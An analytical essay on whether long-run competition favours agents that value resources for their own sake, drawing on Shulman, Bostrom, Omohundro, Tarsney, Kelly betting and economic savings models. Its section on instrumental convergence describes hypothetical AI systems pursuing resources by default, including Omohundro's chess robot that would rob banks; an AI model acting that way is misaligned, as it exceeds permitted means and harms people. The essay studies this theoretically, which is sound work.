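# Does selection favour agents that want resources for their own sake?

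## The question, and what selection and instrumental value mean

Whether competition favours agents that want resources for their own sake is a question about the very long run. The usual illustration comes from the researcher Carl Shulman, who in 2012 imagined two advanced civilizations setting out at about the same time to settle an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians (from the Greek word for flourishing) like to turn star systems into large numbers of people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts care only about expanding as fast as they can. Shulman asked how large an advantage the Locusts have, and so how much of the universe would end up as worthwhile lives and how much would be used up by expansion.

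A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it wants only because it helps to get something else. Someone who buys a train ticket to visit her sister values the ticket instrumentally, and would have no use for it if her sister turned up at her door that morning. She may well value the visit terminally. Instrumental accumulators, such as the Eudaimonians, gather resources only to spend them on some further end, while terminal accumulators, such as the Locusts, want the resources themselves, or growth, or expansion. "Spending" here means using resources on a final end in a way that brings in no more of them, so it includes putting on a firework display in one's own garden but not building a factory that builds more factories.

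The argument for the Locusts is that an instrumental accumulator eventually spends resources, and those resources stop earning more. A terminal accumulator reinvests everything, so it grows faster and, given enough time, holds nearly all the resources.

The reply is that a patient agent that wants resources only as a means to other ends can foresee this, compete as hard as its rival, and spend only once competition no longer rewards growth. Until then, the two types act the same way and grow at the same rate, so selection favours neither.

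In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson described a race to colonize space in which settlers who use resources for anything except further settlement fall behind. In 2004 the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the same worry about a society of digital minds, where those that keep time for enjoyment lose ground to those that only work. Shulman later used his two civilizations to reply to this argument, and Hanson accepted the reply on the condition that the patient side has the foresight and self-control to hold out. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, argued more generally in 2013 that agents with quite different hopes for the distant future have much the same reasons to gain influence in the meantime. He later gave the name "strategy-stealing" to copying whatever gains one's rivals influence, whatever one's own values. In a talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe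 Carlsmith reopened the matter with Locusts that gain speed by using up resources the other side would want to keep. By then the dispute had shifted from what happens when an agent spends resources to whether merely intending to spend them puts it at a disadvantage beforehand.

### Why agents with different ends all want resources

The reply works only if the Eudaimonians have reason to go after stars about as hard as the Locusts do. The general reason to expect this is instrumental convergence, the idea that a few intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He included acquiring resources among these drives because space, time, free energy and matter help with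 nearly every goal (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*).

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, illustrated the idea with a robot that wants only to win chess games against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It therefore forms the subgoal of getting more of both, by robbing banks if necessary, since nothing in its one aim counts against that. It also has reason to acquire resources sooner, both because it can use them for longer and because it can keep others from having them. The second reason matters a good deal for a race between civilizations, because it gives even an agent that doesn't value speed for its own sake a motive to be fast.

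In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) objected to the word "drive" because nearly everybody has a reason to file a tax return, but people do not have a drive to file one. He proposed instead the instrumental convergence thesis, that several instrumental values would make an agent more likely to reach its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The puzzle about the Locusts needs both theses, because orthogonality allows the Locusts and the Eudaimonians to be equally intelligent, and convergence gives them reason to pursue the same instrumental values.

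Bostrom also argued that even an agent with a modest goal could have reason to gather vast resources. With mature technology, an agent that cares only about one small region, such as its home planet, could use the rest of the cosmos to build computers that work out better ways of running the planet, or to build thicker defences around it. Self-replicating probes would make this expansion easy, because the agent would only have to produce the first successful probe and its descendants would do the rest. Even an agent told to make 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, provided that checking didn't sacrifice anything it cared about.

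Impatience does not obviously break the argument either. An agent that discounts the future cares little about the stars a probe will reach in a hundred million years, but it cares equally little about the resources needed to launch the probe then, so it would weigh the two much as it would today. This explains why such an agent would keep expanding at late dates, but it does not show that the agent would refrain from spending resources now, which the patient reply requires.

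Bostrom's clearest cases of acquiring resources concern a single superintelligence with no serious rivals. He thought that when agents of similar power compete, acquiring more may not be worthwhile, and a latecomer may find that others have already taken everything within reach. He also thought that such strategic considerations were not yet well understood.

Thirteen years later, Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examined how much of the thesis holds when it is stated formally. Tarsney models an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events towards some final outcome and always maximizes its expected utility. To represent ignorance about what the agent wants, he draws its utilities at random. The draw must favour no outcome in advance, rule out no pattern of preferences, and almost never yield an agent indifferent between all outcomes. At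 any point in the tree, the agent can bring about certain probability distributions over outcomes, and Tarsney counts it as having more power where this set of distributions is larger.

Two of Tarsney's results directly support the thesis. If one position offers everything a second position offers plus something more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first than the second. If the first position extends the second in every direction, so that the agent can get a little more of whatever it wants, the agent chooses the first with probability 1. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to the second case, though he calls the connection somewhat tenuous because it assumes that generic resources improve an agent's prospects whatever its goals.

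Most real choices, however, open some possibilities by closing others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of options by power can cover all such choices and still predict which option a random agent is more likely to prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of one half, with one sixth for each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome gets an expected utility of 1 from A and 5/6 from B. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/3 from A and 1/2 from B. Neither option is clearly the more powerful, and predicting the choice requires knowing which sort of agent is choosing. Tarsney concludes that convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. It may predict rather little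 in a crowded world where no agent can hope for that and pursuing power is very risky.

Gallow is more sceptical. *Instrumental Divergence* also starts from randomly selected desires, and finds that rationality then favours choices that leave less to chance and favours keeping one's desires as they are. But it does not find that an agent whose desires are unknown is more likely than not to pursue resources. One may object that resources are useful because they put an agent in a better position for later choices, so a model that leaves out the relevant later choices will miss their value.

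To answer the question about selection, we need only a much weaker claim than the universal thesis. Shulman gave the Eudaimonians the end of creating happy lives, and more stars make more such lives possible. Their instrumental case for accumulation is therefore about as strong as it could be, which makes them unrepresentative of agents in general. The doubts apply to agents who have enough at some point, who would find the race itself repugnant, or whose end lies in the present. Such agents could drop out early even if the patient reply is right about the Eudaimonians.

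### What selection needs

Selection is a change in the make-up of a population that happens because some heritable types grow or copy themselves faster than others. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three requirements. Members of the population must vary, later members must resemble earlier ones (a loose form of inheritance), and the variation must make some types grow or multiply faster than others. These requirements don't include genes or, strictly speaking, reproduction.

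Firms meet the requirements if they differ in how much of their profit they reinvest, if the policy outlasts the managers who set it, and if it affects their growth. A trust deed that forbids the heirs to touch the capital will preserve a private fortune's character through many generations of trustees, even though the fortune has no offspring. Civilizations can found colonies under standing instructions. Inheritance is easier still for AI systems, because programs can be copied exactly and developers build each new system on the data and designs of the last.

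Small differences in growth rate are enough for one type to dominate if they persist. Suppose two types of firm each start with half of an industry's capital, and one type grows by 3% a year and the other by 2%. After a century the faster type holds about 73% of the capital, and after five centuries more than 99%. By then the slower firms are some 20,000 times larger than when they began, so they have become very rich despite losing almost all of their share. Whether that loss matters depends on whether the total is limited or the larger party can take what the smaller one has.

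An equation that George Price published in 1970 does the bookkeeping for any such process:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Let z be 1 for resources held by terminal accumulators and 0 for all others. Its average, z̄, is the share of all resources that terminal accumulators hold, and Δz̄ is the change in that share over one period. Each holding grows by a factor w, with average w̄. The first term on the right, the covariance, measures selection and is positive if the holdings of agents that want resources for their own sake tend to grow faster. The second term, an average over all holdings, measures changes within a line, as when heirs or copies come to want something their founders did not. The first term is positive for as long as the race lasts if the argument for the Locusts is right, but zero until the race is over if the reply is right. Neither argument covers the second term, which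 could change the share even if both types always grew at the same rate.

The covariance also shows that selection acts on values only through behaviour. Omohundro similarly observed that markets and natural selection penalise irrational behaviour, but act only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. An intention to spend resources in a billion years is not such a weakness unless it puts the agent at a disadvantage now.

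### When competition goes on shaping values

Selection takes time, and someone may stop it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future may be good or bad under this definition. The world must end up persistently and significantly different from what the dominant actors would have chosen beforehand, had they been able to choose. Competition alone is not enough, since people can set up markets and elections on purpose.

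Assadi names three conditions that could each prevent this. A world government might ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that nobody wants. Without a world government, separate powers might coordinate well enough to restrain one another. Or defence might be so much easier than attack that each power could ignore its rivals and live as it liked. In Shulman's universe, such an advantage for defence would let the Eudaimonians devote a star system to happy lives as soon as they settled it, though they might then reach fewer stars. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when none of the three conditions holds, its minimum probability is the product of the probabilities that each condition is absent, given that the earlier ones are absent too. If each of these probabilities is one half, the minimum is one in eight.

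Many practices that look like competitive handicaps survive today, but Assadi gives two reasons why that might not last. First, wealth per head is far above subsistence, which leaves room for choices that put people at a competitive disadvantage. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, growing populations could eventually use up that surplus. Second, technology has been changing too fast for any set of institutions to win out at any one level of it. The survival of generous spenders today is therefore weak evidence about a competition lasting millions of years. Assadi also suggests that technology might limit value drift, since AI systems need not age, can protect stored values with error correction, and might be reset if their goals change.

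Assadi's historical example is farming. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but an acre of crops supports more people than an acre of forage, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over land. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Assadi presents this as a case of competition overriding what most people would have wanted, and it surely was. The bands that took up farming copied their rivals, but it is unclear from this example how much else about them had to change. They gave up a way of life, and to the extent that they valued it for itself, they lost what they were competing to keep. If they cared about their children or their gods, they may have kept what they valued after they became farmers.

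## What it can mean to want resources for their own sake

The foragers who took up farming lost whatever they valued in the old way of life itself, so the effect of competition on an agent, including the Locusts, depends on exactly what the agent values. An agent that wants resources for their own sake might value the stock it holds, the act of acquiring more, or the speed at which it grows. "Terminal accumulator" covers all three kinds of agent, though they would behave quite differently.

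### Misers, acquirers and expanders

A miser values what it holds. Suppose a miser has a hundred gold coins in a chest and could lend them at 5% a year. With the interest reinvested, the loan would be worth about 13,000 coins after a century, but the chest would be empty until then. A miser that wants a full chest at every moment will refuse to lend, and a neighbour who lends will end up about 130 times richer. A miser that cares only about how much it will own in a hundred years will lend. It wants growth as a means to a larger stock, much as the Eudaimonians want stars as a means to happy lives.

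Misers also have a reason to avoid burning, the destruction of resources for a small gain in speed or position. Suppose a miser owns ten star systems and could use up three of them to reach an eleventh a century sooner. It would then have eight systems instead of the eleven it would have had by waiting, so it would do this only if the head start eventually brought in more than the three systems it lost.

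An acquirer values each gain and does not mind losing things afterwards. Some stamp collectors are a little like this. They enjoy the hunt, and once an album is full they sell it cheaply and start another. An agent that gains ten units, gives them away and gains them again will have acquired fifty units after five rounds, without ever holding more than ten. A far-sighted acquirer may build up its holdings first and give them away later, because larger holdings allow larger acquisitions. But it then has the same problem as the Eudaimonians, because it has something to spend its resources on and must decide when to start.

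An expander, such as one of Shulman's Locusts, values growing or spreading as fast as possible. It doesn't value what lies behind its frontier and will use it up for any gain in speed, however small, so it may own little at the end. A civilization that crossed the universe as a thin shell of probes, leaving burnt-out stars behind it, would have expanded very fast but might hold fewer usable resources than a slower rival. Expanding territory fastest and growing wealth fastest are different aims, but in an empty universe, where whoever arrives first gets the stars, they mostly lead to the same actions.

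In all three cases, agents can also differ in whose holdings count. An agent might care about its own holdings or those of its copies, or it might be content for any successor to have the resources.

### Two definitions of "locust"

Carlsmith kept Shulman's name for these agents but changed what they want. His locusts want to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. He contrasted the locusts, which just want to burn resources, with an agent that gathers resources to turn them into paperclips.

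Growing and consuming often go together, as when an agent burns a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, but an agent can also consume without growing. Suppose a star is so far behind the frontier that nothing done with it could help the expansion. Shulman's Locusts would have no reason to touch it. Carlsmith's would burn it if they really value consumption, and they would then be using it for something they value rather than for expansion. If they also burned stars that could have helped the frontier, they would slow themselves down. An agent that values consumption for its own sake would have to put off that consumption until the race was over, just as the Eudaimonians would have to put off their happy lives.

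Carlsmith probably had in mind consumption that feeds growth. Later in the talk he described a locust world as one with constant selection towards agents that intrinsically value whatever promotes their long-term power, growth and consumption of resources. This reading fits the argument about competition better, but if a locust is by definition whatever competition rewards, then it is trivially true that competition rewards locusts. The claim is worth arguing about only if we can say what an agent wants without first checking whether it won.

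Carlsmith also thought the word "locust" was biasing. It suggests a mindless swarm, but an agent that wants to consume everything within reach has to build spaceships, solve new problems and perhaps fight other intelligent agents, so it has reason to become as intelligent as it can. When an audience member asked about agents that are only partly locust-like, Carlsmith said he regretted using a term that likened such beings to pests, and wondered whether "power maximizer" would be better.

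The new name, "power maximizer", is fairer, but it describes a slightly different agent. A power maximizer would not burn a star just to burn it, since that reduces what it can do later. Power is also hard to put on a single scale. Tarsney showed that no ranking of options by power can predict every choice, and Carlsmith pointed out that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. "Maximizer" is ambiguous too, because when a policy's results are uncertain, an agent can maximize how much it will have on average or how much it will typically have, and these can require opposite policies.

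### Why wanting more is not the same as growing fastest

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who learns the results of baseball games over a private wire while he can still bet on them at even money. If the wire were perfect, he would bet everything he had on every game and double his money each time. But the wire is noisy, so he sometimes backs the wrong team and must decide how much of his money to risk.

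Suppose he wins 60% of the time. Each dollar he stakes brings back $1.20 on average, so to maximize his expected holdings he should stake everything in every round. After ten rounds his expected holdings are 1.2^10, or about 6.2 times what he started with. But he still has money only if he has won all ten bets, and the probability of that is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. In that case he has 1,024 times what he started with, and in every other case he has nothing. After a hundred rounds his expected holdings are about 83 million times what he started with, and the chance that he has any money is less than one in a billion trillion.

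If he instead stakes a fixed fraction f of whatever he has, a win multiplies his holdings by 1 + f and a loss multiplies them by 1 − f. Because gains and losses multiply, their logarithms add, and over many rounds the share of wins settles down to the probability of winning, p, and the share of losses to q = 1 − p. The logarithm of his holdings therefore grows in each round by an average of

G = p ln(1 + f) + q ln(1 − f)

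This is highest where p/(1 + f) = q/(1 − f), which gives f = p − q. With a 60% chance of winning, the gambler should stake 0.6 − 0.4, or 20%, of his holdings each round. At this stake, called the Kelly fraction, his holdings typically grow by about 2% a round. Other stakes compare as follows.

| Share staked each round | Growth in expected holdings per round | Typical growth per round |
|---|---|---|
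| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 39% | 7.8% | about 0 |
| 50% | 10% | −3.3% |
| 100% | 20% | ruin at the first loss |

A gambler who stakes half of his money each round has a high expected return but will almost certainly end up poor. Betting too little also leaves a gambler with less than he could have made. *The Kelly Criterion*, an online tutorial, considers a player who starts with $100 and bets $1 on each of 300 tosses of the same 60% coin. She can expect to win $60. If she staked 20% of her holdings each time, she would typically finish with about $42,000. A miser willing to bet only one coin at a time would be in the same position as the flat bettor.

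The statistician Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, proved that maximizing the expected logarithm of one's holdings is the best long-run policy in two ways. No other policy reaches a very large fortune faster, and the holdings of anyone whose policy keeps differing from it become vanishingly small by comparison. Both results cover policies that change from round to round as well as those that always stake the same fraction.

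These results assume that the game goes on and that the gambler can reinvest his winnings. Kelly gave the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This gambler should make the bet with the highest expected return, since a loss does not shrink his later bets. Kelly also accepted that if the game were to stop after a known number of bets, the right stake would depend on how the gambler felt about being rich and being broke. Breiman worked out the best policy for a gambler with a fixed number of tosses left to reach a target. This policy is different again, because money beyond the target is useless and so is any sum that falls short of it.

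Wanting resources for their own sake doesn't determine how an agent weighs a small chance of a vast fortune against a good chance of a moderate one. An agent can therefore want as many resources as possible and still be almost certain to lose everything.

### Which gamblers selection rewards

Whether selection removes the all-in gamblers depends on whether they all lose at the same time. Suppose a single coin decides every bet for two types with equal holdings, all-in gamblers who stake everything each round and Kelly gamblers who stake 20%. The first loss wipes out every all-in gambler. Before that loss, though, selection can appear to favour recklessness. After five wins in a row, the all-in gamblers have multiplied their holdings by 32 and the Kelly gamblers by about 2.5, so the all-in gamblers own 93% of everything.

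If each gambler instead has a separate coin, and a million of each type start with one dollar apiece, only about 6,000 of the all-in gamblers have any money left after ten rounds. Each of them has $1,024, for a total of about $6.2 million, while the Kelly gamblers have about $1.5 million in total. The all-in gamblers therefore have about 81% of the wealth, even though more than 99% of them are broke.

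The type can't keep this up unless its winners divide. If each survivor keeps staking everything on one coin, about one will be left after 27 rounds, and soon none. But if every winner splits its doubled holdings between two copies that bet on separate coins, the number of gamblers grows by about 20% a round and the type has hardly any chance of dying out. Animals do this automatically, because success for them means having more offspring, and a civilization could do it by letting each colony bet separately. An agent that owned a million small holdings and could bet each on its own coin wouldn't need a special taste for risk either. It would stake nearly everything even under the Kelly policy, because good and bad luck would almost cancel out across the holdings.

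In *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, Robson (1996) derived the general result for biological populations. If the environment is fixed, selection favours the type with the most expected offspring. If it varies at random, selection favours a type that is less averse to risks each individual runs separately than to risks everyone shares. In a mailing-list message titled *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) suggested that this might explain why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war, plague or ecological collapse.

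When risks are shared, selection can favour a type whose members don't each try to get as much as they can, and some of them may choose badly for themselves. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* (Zhang, Brennan and Lo, 2014) describes a population in which the sun shines on everyone in 80% of generations and rain falls on everyone in the rest. One action yields three offspring in sunshine and none in rain, and the other does the reverse. An individual that wanted as many offspring as possible would choose the first action, but a type that always does so dies out in the first rainy generation. The type that grows fastest chooses the first action 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. It multiplies by 2.4 in a sunny generation, shrinks to 60% of its size in a rainy one, and typically grows by about 82% per generation. If the weather were separate for each individual,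 always choosing the first action would win.

The contrast between shared and separate risks does not hold in every model. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, discuss an objection by Robatto and Szentes, who let births and deaths happen continuously, at rates that do not depend on age. In their model, a population that passes through good and bad periods does as well as one that always grows at the average rate. Robson and Samuelson later showed that the contrast generally returns when fertility or mortality changes with age, for instance when individuals have to wait before they can reproduce. Space colonization looks more like a case with such a wait, since a probe brings in nothing until it arrives.

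There is some experimental evidence that people distinguish risks they share with others from risks they face alone. Robson and Robalino report a study by Oprea and Robalino in which subjects chose how many boxes to stack, from 0 to 50, before a laser fired at a random height. If the laser missed the stack, they earned money for every box, and if it hit, they earned nothing. Someone indifferent to risk would stack 25. Subjects playing alone stacked 19.5 on average, and they stacked fewer when the same laser would decide the earnings of 30 other people. The extra caution persisted even when their choice had no effect on the others, but disappeared when they tended to win when the others lost. Standard expected utility theory, in which people care only about their own chances, does not predict this. But the effect was small, and an evolved aversion to shared risk is only one possible explanation.

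The Kelly policy can also lose if the contest is short and only the leader matters. Suppose a thousand all-in gamblers with separate coins play ten rounds against any number of Kelly gamblers, and whoever has the most at the end takes everything. A Kelly gambler who wins every round has 6.2 times the original stake. There is a 99.8% chance that at least one all-in gambler survives, with 1,024 times the original stake, and wins. Simulation results are consistent with this. In *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, adding more competing types to a population of limited size produced a preference for risk. *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history* also found that keeping only the top performers has qualitatively different effects from rewarding everyone in proportion to success.

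### Which accumulator the argument against spenders needs

The argument that competition favours terminal accumulators depends on the leak, the share of its resources that an agent spends in each period while competition continues. But an agent with no leak can still grow slowly. A miser who keeps all his money in a chest spends nothing, yet he falls behind a neighbour who lends at 5% and spends a tenth of the interest.

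The argument therefore depends on a particular kind of expander, one that values the long-run growth of everything it and its copies hold, and cares about territory only as far as it adds to that total. It also has to judge correctly which risks its copies share, so that it keeps some resources in reserve against those and bets heavily where the risks are separate. This is much more specific than an agent that wants resources for their own sake, and it is formidable mostly because it handles risk well.

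Agents with other final ends can have that skill too. Kelly remarked that his gambler's policy had nothing to do with the value the gambler attached to money, and a gambler who plans to give his winnings to a hospital can stake 20% as easily as one who loves money. Both kinds of agent can also make the opposite mistake. Eudaimonians who think twice as many happy lives are exactly twice as good, and who care only about the expected number, have the same reason to stake everything on each round as a miser who values coins in that way.

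## The argument that spending loses the race

Agents with any final end can learn to handle risk, so suppose that an expander and a Eudaimonian civilization handle it equally well, start with the same resources, and earn the same return on their investments. According to the argument against spenders, the Eudaimonians will still fall behind, because they spend some of their resources on things other than growth and so have less to invest.

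The argument has five premises:

1. Final ends cost resources. Matter and energy that support people leading happy lives cannot also go into building more probes.
2. Agents pay this cost while the competition is still going on.
3. Resources compound, so a unit spent today also costs everything that it would have earned later.
4. Later generations inherit the difference. A spender's heirs, colonies or copies go on spending, and a non-spender's go on reinvesting.
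5. A terminal accumulator pays no matching cost, because reinvesting already gives it what it wants.

If all of these are true, the spender's share of the total keeps shrinking for as long as the competition lasts, even if it spends very little. But agents can pursue some final ends without losing resources. For example, someone who loves growing vegetables can sell them at a profit. And some agents that want resources for their own sake do give up growth, such as a miser who insists on keeping a full chest. The patient reply sets these cases aside and is that agents don't have to spend resources on their ends while the competition is going on.

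### Bostrom's future without play

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, gave an early statement of the argument. He imagined human minds turned into software that can copy itself almost instantly. In his "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, these minds may remain conscious, but humour, love, games, art and dancing become rare or disappear. Our taste for such things helped our ancestors survive and have children, but it may not help anyone in the future. The minds that spread best might be those that do dull work without a break. Bostrom called agents that keep their enjoyments "eudaemonic", and argued that in such a world the hard workers would prevail even if they started as a minority. He offered the scenario as a possibility rather than a prediction, to show that we have no good reason to trust evolution to lead somewhere we would like.

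Present-day humans are poor evidence against this argument. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank he could find, and hardly anyone does. Today's high incomes might not last, since software minds could double their numbers in days, faster than any economy could grow. Average income would then fall towards what it costs to keep a copy running, and a copy that took afternoons off might be unable to pay for the computer it runs on.

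Bostrom also considered whether play might give a competitive advantage that makes up for the resources it uses. A peacock's tail is a burden, but it attracts mates because only a fit bird can carry one, and human parties and poetry may work in a similar way. He doubted that this would preserve them. Software minds need no courtship, and an auditor could check their qualities using fewer resources than a display would need to prove them, much as a bank today asks for a customer's statements rather than looking at their watch. Even if wasteful displays survived, they might not be worth having. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed by destroying their wealth in public.

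Bostrom distinguished two ways eudaemonic agents could lose. They might gradually lose what they own and die out, or they might keep their numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrank. Compounding alone would only shrink their share, unless the richer agents also robbed them or priced them out of something they needed. He thought even the milder outcome would be a disaster, because the hard workers would consume resources that others could have put to better use.

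Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt that a free market would solve the problem, even though people who value play could pay for it and invest the rest. Powerful competitors might steal from the eudaemonic agents or get favourable treatment from governments. The eudaemonic agents' own values might change over time. And if a million people would each like the world to contain play in the distant future, each may leave the others to pay for it.

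He also observed that eudaemonic powers who foresaw defeat might cut back on their enjoyments before anyone overran them, and he counted this as losing early. In his reply, Shulman treats much the same behaviour as a way of winning, provided the enjoyments resume afterwards.

### What a small leak costs

Suppose an agent's investments grow by a factor R each year (1.05 for a return of 5%), and the agent spends a share s of its wealth at the start of each year. If it has w now, it will have R(1 − s)w a year later, while a rival that started with the same amount and spent nothing will have Rw. The return cancels when we compare them. After t years, the spender's wealth as a fraction of the non-spender's is

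(1 − s)^t

With a leak of 1% a year, this is 0.99^100, or about 37%, after a century and about 0.7% after five centuries.

Spending less only delays the result. An agent that spends one millionth of its wealth each year barely falls behind in a century, but it has 37% of the wealth of a rival that spends nothing after a million years, and less than 0.005% after ten million. A race between civilizations could easily last that long.

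The argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that spenders and non-spenders earn the same returns. An agent that spends 1% of its wealth a year but earns 6.06% on its investments keeps level with a non-spender that earns 5%. The second is that the spending continues at a similar rate. If an agent spends 1% in the first year and then halves the percentage every year, its wealth never falls below about 98% of the non-spender's. So the argument needs a reason why an agent would keep spending a fixed share of its wealth, or at least a share that doesn't shrink quickly.

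### Why patience does not stop the leak

Impatience is one such reason. Economists describe it with a discount factor, β, the weight an agent gives to next year's benefits compared with this year's. An agent with β = 0.95 values a benefit next year at 95% of the same benefit this year, and an agent with β = 1 values them equally. Whether an agent with β = 1 saves everything until the end of the race depends on how quickly the value of extra spending falls off within each year.

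Suppose an agent lives forever, earns 5% a year and doesn't discount the future, and that spending c in a year is worth −1/c to it. Spending 1 unit is then worth −1, spending 2 units is worth −1/2, and spending 4 units is worth −1/4. As spending rises, its value approaches zero but never reaches it, so the agent gains less and less from becoming richer.

At a spending level of c, one more small unit is worth about 1/c² per unit. If the agent saves that unit, it has 1.05 units to spend next year. It should therefore keep shifting spending into the future until

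1/c² (this year) = 1.05/c² (next year)

Next year's spending must therefore be √1.05 times this year's, so spending grows by about 2.5% a year. Wealth grows at the same rate, about half as fast as the investments, because the agent spends about 2.4% of its wealth every year. After a century the agent has 1.05^−50, or about 9%, of what a non-spender would have. After five centuries it has about one part in 200,000.

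This agent's reasoning is sound. It cares about all years equally and knows that it will be far richer later, when an extra unit will do it little good, so it spends some now, while it is relatively poor. A parent might likewise give more to a poor child than to a rich one. A higher return puts the agent further behind non-spenders. If investments doubled every year, it would spend 29% of its wealth annually and have only 3% of a non-spender's wealth after ten years.

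Now suppose instead that spending c is worth ln c, so that each doubling of a year's spending adds the same amount of value. Over an endless future this agent has no best plan, since it could always improve on any fixed leak by choosing a smaller one. But if it plans for T years, it should spend 1/T of its wealth in the first year, 1/(T − 1) of the remainder in the second, and so on. After t years its wealth relative to a non-spender's is

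(1 − 1/T) × (1 − 1/(T − 1)) × … × (1 − 1/(T − t + 1)) = (T − t)/T

After a century, a spender with a horizon of a thousand years still has 90% of the non-spender's wealth, and one with a horizon of a million years has 99.99%.

If value is proportional to spending, the agent spends nothing until the last year, because a unit saved becomes 1.05 units a year later, each worth as much as the original. The table gives the wealth of four agents as a share of a non-spender's. All four earn 5% a year, don't discount and plan for a thousand years.

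| Value of spending c in a year | After 100 years | After 500 years | After 900 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/c | 9% | 0.0005% | less than a billionth |
| ln c | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| √c | almost 100% | almost 100% | 99% |
| c | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All four are equally patient. They differ in γ, a number that measures how fast extra spending loses its value, so that one more unit is worth 1/c^γ. It is 2 in the top row, then 1, 1/2 and 0. For an agent that spends a constant share of its wealth, the share it saves each year is

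β^(1/γ) × R^((1 − γ)/γ)

and its wealth grows by a factor of (βR)^(1/γ). The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley derive a more general version of the saving formula, for a trader who bets on coin tosses. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, give a formula that reduces to this one when the trader is certain of the outcome.

Diminishing returns cause a leak only if they apply year by year. Suppose the Eudaimonians care about the total number of happy lives ever lived, and care less about each extra life as the total rises. If they know what return they will get, they should still save everything until the end, because the largest total is best no matter how slowly its value increases. But they will spend early if they want happy people in every century. The formulas also leave out any effect of the agent's wealth on its safety. An agent that expects a richer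 rival to rob it has another reason to delay spending.

### The most patient household

In 1928 Frank Ramsey conjectured that a society whose members discount the future at different rates would split in two, with the thrifty living in bliss and the rest at subsistence. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this for households that live forever, have fixed discount factors, and cannot borrow against future wages. In the long run, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages.

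The interest rate brings this about. A household adds to its capital if βR (its discount factor times the gross return on capital) is greater than 1 and runs it down if βR is less than 1. The return falls as capital accumulates. Suppose one household has a discount factor of 0.97 and another has 0.95. The more patient household keeps adding to its capital until the return falls to 3.1%, but the other needs a return of at least 5.3% to maintain its capital, so it sells until it has nothing left. The economist Hayashi points out that if the interest rate never fell, one group's wealth would shrink away and another's would grow without limit.

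This result gives the argument against spenders less support than it seems to. The losing household loses because it is impatient, which the Eudaimonians need not be. The patient household, which wins, also spends. Once its capital has stopped growing, it consumes everything the capital earns beyond upkeep, about 3% of its wealth a year. It keeps all the capital because no other household spends a smaller share of its wealth. A household that never spent would go on investing at 3.1%, and the return would soon be too low for the patient household to keep its capital.

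In most such models nobody wants wealth for itself. Michau, Ono and Schlegl (2023), in *The Preference for Wealth and Inequality*, study households that do. They quote John Maynard Keynes, who thought that rich families before the First World War saved for their children "only in theory". The model's households value both consumption and wealth, and care relatively more about wealth as they get richer. When the interest rate is above the economy's growth rate, families above a certain level of wealth grow richer without limit, and the wealth of families below it falls to a low level. When the interest rate is below the growth rate, all families converge on the same wealth.

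If the return on capital also adjusts, a vanishingly small fraction of families may end up with almost unlimited wealth. The other families would earn high wages and consume as much as the economy can sustain, so they would live well despite having lost in Bostrom's milder sense. Michau and colleagues also simulate a more realistic economy in which a fifth of households want wealth for itself and keep this preference for three generations on average. Their fortunes grow until the preference disappears, and then the heirs gradually spend them. The argument that spenders lose therefore holds only if the taste for wealth lasts about as long as the race. In these models, a low discount rate has much the same effects as a love of wealth, so a rich dynasty is not evidence of one rather than the other.

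Newcomers can also prevent the most patient agents from owning everything. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin model an economy where new agents keep arriving with no wealth. They prove that in some cases the most patient agents still end up with all the capital, while in others less patient agents keep some of it.

### Selection among families that must eat

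All of these models take people's preferences as given. Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, ask which preferences natural selection would produce. In their model, the population grows or shrinks depending on how people live, and in equilibrium it is as large as the environment can sustain. The people who remain follow the "golden rule" of saving, which means they save at the rate that permanently gives each generation the highest possible consumption. They act as if they cared equally about the average welfare of every generation.

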